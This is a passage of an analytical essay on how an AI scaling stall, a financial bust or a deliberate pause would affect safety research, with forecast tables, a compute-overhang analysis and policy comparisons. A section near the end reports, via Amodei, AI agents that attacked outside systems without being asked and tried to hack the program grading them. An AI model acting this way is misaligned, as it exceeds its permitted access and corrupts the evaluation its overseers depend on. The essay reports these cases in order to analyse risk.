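The third possibility is a bust followed by a rebound. Investors stop lending, weaker companies fail and spending falls, then a few years later the survivors expand again. A fall in share prices is not enough to cause a bust. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, the year OpenAI trained GPT-4. AI took many years to recover from its earlier funding collapses, but the next recovery would probably be quicker because the survivors would have paying customers.

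People living through one kind of plateau could easily mistake it for another. In November 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the AI industry, discussed a statement by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The newsletter had earlier predicted that if scaling hit a real wall, investment would collapse, appetite for regulation would fall and advanced AI would arrive later. It also noted that the first reasoning models might offer a way forward, which they did. Anyone who had put off safety work because of the apparent wall would have been badly prepared for the next two years, when the time horizon of the best models reached 27 hours.

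### How a slowdown changes a forecast

A hypothetical example illustrates how a stall would affect a forecast. Suppose that, starting in 2027, there is a 10% chance each year that a developer builds AI with some dangerous capability, if nobody has already done so. The chance that nobody has built it after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below one half when n = 7, so the median date is 2033.

Now suppose that scaling stalls at the end of 2029, and the yearly chance falls to a third of its old value, or about 3.3%. For any later year, the chance that nobody has built dangerous AI by the end of that year is

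0.9³ × 0.967^(year − 2029)

This reaches 50% around the end of 2040. The last column of the table shows a bust that cuts the yearly chance to 3.3% for only three years. The yearly chance then rises to 20% for two years as developers catch up, before returning to 10%.

| Chance of dangerous AI by the end of | No stall | Lasting stall after 2029 | Bust and full rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
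| 2032 | 47% | 34% | 34% |
| 2035 | 61% | 41% | 62% |
| 2040 | 77% | 50% | 78% |

A lasting stall moves the median by about seven years but leaves the 27% chance of dangerous AI before the end of 2029 unchanged. The bust makes the world safer for a few years, but the benefit is gone by 2035.

A possible stall lowers the estimated risk even less than a certain one. A planner who gives the lasting stall a 30% chance and otherwise expects no stall should put the chance of dangerous AI by the end of 2035 at about 55% (0.7 × 61% + 0.3 × 41%), only six points lower than if a stall were impossible.

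Safeguards that AI will need before 2030 are therefore equally urgent whether or not a stall is likely. But a stall would make slower projects more worthwhile. A research programme that needs until the end of 2036 has a 35% chance of finishing before dangerous AI arrives without a stall, and a 58% chance with a lasting one.

### What researchers could do with the time

Extra time for safety research is more useful now than it would have been a few years ago. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI in 2023 made little sense because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for safety to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the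 risk of something going seriously wrong.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would benefit most from a plateau. Amodei has written that AI as a whole is further ahead than interpretability research and is advancing very quickly. The length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a team that spends two years studying today's best model will finish when new models can complete tasks about 100 times as long. During a plateau, the model the team studied would still be one of the best.

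Evaluators would also have time to catch up. METR had to add harder tasks this year because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. Legislators need time as well, since most measures in the strictest congressional proposal would take effect 18 months after it became law.

A plateau could delay safe and very capable AI, which might save many lives. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, weighs those lives against the safety benefits of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would end both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if that year's safety work lowers the chance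 of an AI catastrophe by enough. The reduction needed is 0.1 percentage points for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival, and 1 percentage point for someone concerned with the lives of people alive today.

Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily achieve this for several years but perhaps not for decades, because they would solve the easiest problems first. The calculation assumes that they keep working at full strength during the delay, which is much less certain in a bust.

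### Why the time might be wasted

Developers pay their safety teams out of the same budgets as their other teams, and many of the donors who support independent safety research hold technology shares. A crash would therefore reduce both sources at once. A company in trouble would probably first protect the staff whose work brings in customers.

Debt also makes it more expensive to delay a model for safety work. If a one-gigawatt data centre stood idle for six weeks while its owner improved safeguards, the interest on its $38 billion cost would be about $220 million at 5%, or $790 million at the 18% that some CoreWeave bonds recently yielded. In practice the owner would use the chips for other work, but a company that needs revenue to make its next debt payment has a strong reason to release a model early. Anthropic delayed its next model while its revenue was growing quickly.

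Rivals could use a stall to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leader that stopped would lose its advantage within a year. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash could speed up China's rise.

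Even a much poorer rival could eventually catch up with a leader that stopped completely. Carlsmith uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months:

- A rival with 10% of the leader's compute needs log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years.
- A rival with 1% needs about 6.6 halvings, or roughly four and a half years.

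Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if developers cut back on research, which would lengthen both periods. A company that only froze its budget would also keep finding better methods, so poorer rivals would gain on it much more slowly. But a crash would let followers rent or buy failed companies' chips cheaply, at least where export controls allowed it. By the end of a long stall, many more organisations, including developers of open-weight models, might be able to build AI as capable as today's best models. Safeguards that depend on a few careful companies would then be much weaker.

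Politicians might lose interest too. In *Bubble Politics*, the AI policy writer Leicht expects the leading developers to keep making progress after a market correction, but advocates of AI safety to lose credibility. Many of them gained their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected, and politicians might not distinguish a fall in share prices from a failure of the technology. Leicht reports that policymakers were already asking what the GPT-5 "flop" meant for AI.

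Some campaigners hope for the opposite, because weakened companies would have less money for lobbying and an angry public might support tougher rules. That is plausible, since many voters opposed data centres in November while the industry was still booming. But anger over lost investments would not necessarily lead to rules about dangerous capabilities, which state bills on data centres hardly address. Leicht thinks a small crash could help if it separated the debate about AI risk from the success of particular products, since some of the most serious risks come from models that companies use only internally.

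### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is unused or cheaper computing that lets capability jump when a pause ends. Suppose governments banned the training of stronger models for three years while chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. When the ban ended, the same budget would buy about 3.3 times as much computing (1.49³). If researchers had also kept improving their methods at the old rate of 2.8× a year, a developer's effective compute could jump about 73-fold (3.3 × 2.8³).

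Effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year, so the 73-fold jump would equal about 19 months of progress, and the 3.3-fold jump from chips alone would equal about five months. The three-year ban would therefore have delayed AI by between 17 and 31 months, unless investors also made up for the spending growth they had missed.

The objection to such a pause is that several steps of progress would come at once afterward, leaving safety researchers little time with each new level of AI and society little time to adapt. Sam Altman used to make a related argument for building advanced AI early, while there was little spare computing power for it to use. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that he contradicted this argument in 2024 by pushing for an enormous expansion of computing infrastructure.

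There is little historical evidence that technologies jump ahead after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies. It found no good example of a steady trend that an outside event interrupted and that then caught up quickly.

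The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, and major gains resumed only in 1963, when a driver first broke the record in a car with a jet engine, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very fast for two years, but it never quite returned to its old trend, and another pause followed. Fibre-optic cables caught up fully after a pause, but the cause of that pause was technical, as engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work.

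AI Impacts suggests three reasons why such jumps are rare:

- Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. American scientists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the pause a year later with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it.
- Investors and skilled staff leave a field during a ban, and the staff return slowly.
- Suppliers invest less in improving an input after losing one of its main buyers. This matters for AI because it buys such a large share of the most advanced chips.

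One reply, on the AI Impacts blog, is that progress in most of these technologies was limited by research specific to them, whereas AI progress may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is partly convincing because chips have other buyers, but a worldwide collapse in AI spending would slow improvements in chips much more than a ban on training in one country would.

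Idle chips also wear out. If the AI computing power added each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, about 60% of the stock is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years and all buying stopped, 84% of the computing power would remain after three years, 60% after four and none after five. A short bust could therefore leave surviving companies a large stock of cheap computing, but a long one would not.

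A stall in spending would create much less overhang than a ban, because developers would still use cheaper chips and better methods as they arrived. The danger from overhang is greatest after a ban on large training runs that doesn't restrict chipmaking or research, or after a short bust that leaves many working chips idle.

### A bust compared with a deliberate pause

A financial bust and a deliberate pause could both halt a training run, but they would leave safety researchers in very different positions.

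| | Financial bust | Deliberate, monitored pause |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Lenders lose confidence | Developers or governments judge the next step too dangerous |
| Who slows down | Mostly companies that rely on borrowed money | Every developer that the rules cover |
| Who checks | No one in particular | Evaluators with access to the companies |
| Safety research | Probably loses money and staff | Can continue, and may grow |
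| What ends it | Investors return | Developers meet an agreed standard |
| Main danger | Richer rivals carry on | Secret projects, and too much power for whoever enforces the rules |

Amodei opposes a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and developers can build it safely. He wants development to slow down, with outside evaluators working inside each company and having roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank regulators do. Anthropic has already begun working with such a team. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones.

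Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long such rules would delay automation. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay. In the group's model, a 60–90 day waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay them by two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

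A bust that halved compute growth could cause a longer delay, of about nine months for AI that can do month-long tasks, though this is a different milestone from Lifland's.

Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, resuming slowly only if China refused. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its members disagree with Amodei mainly about how hard alignment is, and nobody can settle that by testing yet because the systems in question don't exist.

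An agreement between rivals may be less fragile than it looks. Carlsmith imagines two countries, each deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence. The country that gets there first faces a 50% risk of extinction, and its rival faces 60%. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since this lowers its risk from 60% to 50%. But if it expects its rival to wait, rushing raises its risk from 10% to 50%. With these invented numbers, both countries can prefer to wait if each trusts the other to wait. A bust would not create this trust, and a country whose companies still had money might see its rival's crash as a chance to get ahead.

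Trust would be hard to maintain because the parties have to verify each other's conduct. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they can't easily detect a small team working on better methods. Any agreement also needs a way to approve safe projects. A national regulator could read a company's secret plans and approve them, but China and the United States would each fear that an international inspector might pass its plans to the other. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for a few years but doubts it could do so for decades.

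### What existing models can already do wrong

A plateau would not protect anyone from the models that companies already sell. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. According to Amodei, the targets were unrelated to the agents' task, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the program that graded their work. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

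That forecast depends on more capable models, so a plateau would make the worst version less likely. But companies could still run far more agents. With better chips, the same budget could pay for about seven times as many copies of a model within five years. Cheaper copies would also help criminals, who could use an open-weight model without its developer's safeguards.

An interviewee who wants AI to slow down now told Reed that current models are far from fully adopted, which leaves a large "product overhang". Businesses could therefore keep gaining from AI during a pause in scaling, but they would also give agents access to more email accounts, code and payment systems, so accidents would probably become more common even if the models stayed the same.

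### Safety work that pays off in every future

Work on the weaknesses of current models would be useful whether or not scaling stalls. Developers can limit what agents can access, monitor them while they work, and protect model weights from theft. They will need these controls very soon if progress continues, and for years if it stops, as the number of agents grows.

Laws are also more durable if they apply to any model that reaches a measured level of capability. A rule tied to a date might lapse during a lull, and a rule tied to the cost of training would miss an equally capable model that better methods made cheaper to train. A capability rule would have little effect during a bust but would apply again as soon as the surviving developers recovered. It needs reliable tests, so research on evaluation comes first.

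Evaluators inside companies would help people find out whether AI progress had really stalled. Outsiders can see data centres, bond yields and published models, but they can't tell whether researchers have found a better method. A company could appear to have stalled while its unreleased models were improving. Evaluators could report that and give governments some warning before a rebound.

Safety organisations can also prepare for a loss of income. Suppose one has four years of spending invested entirely in technology shares. If a crash halved the shares' value and donations stopped, the organisation would run out of money after two years, a year before the end of the three-year bust in the table. Savings in safer assets would let it keep its researchers, who could then use idle chips and cheaper computing to study unchanged models.
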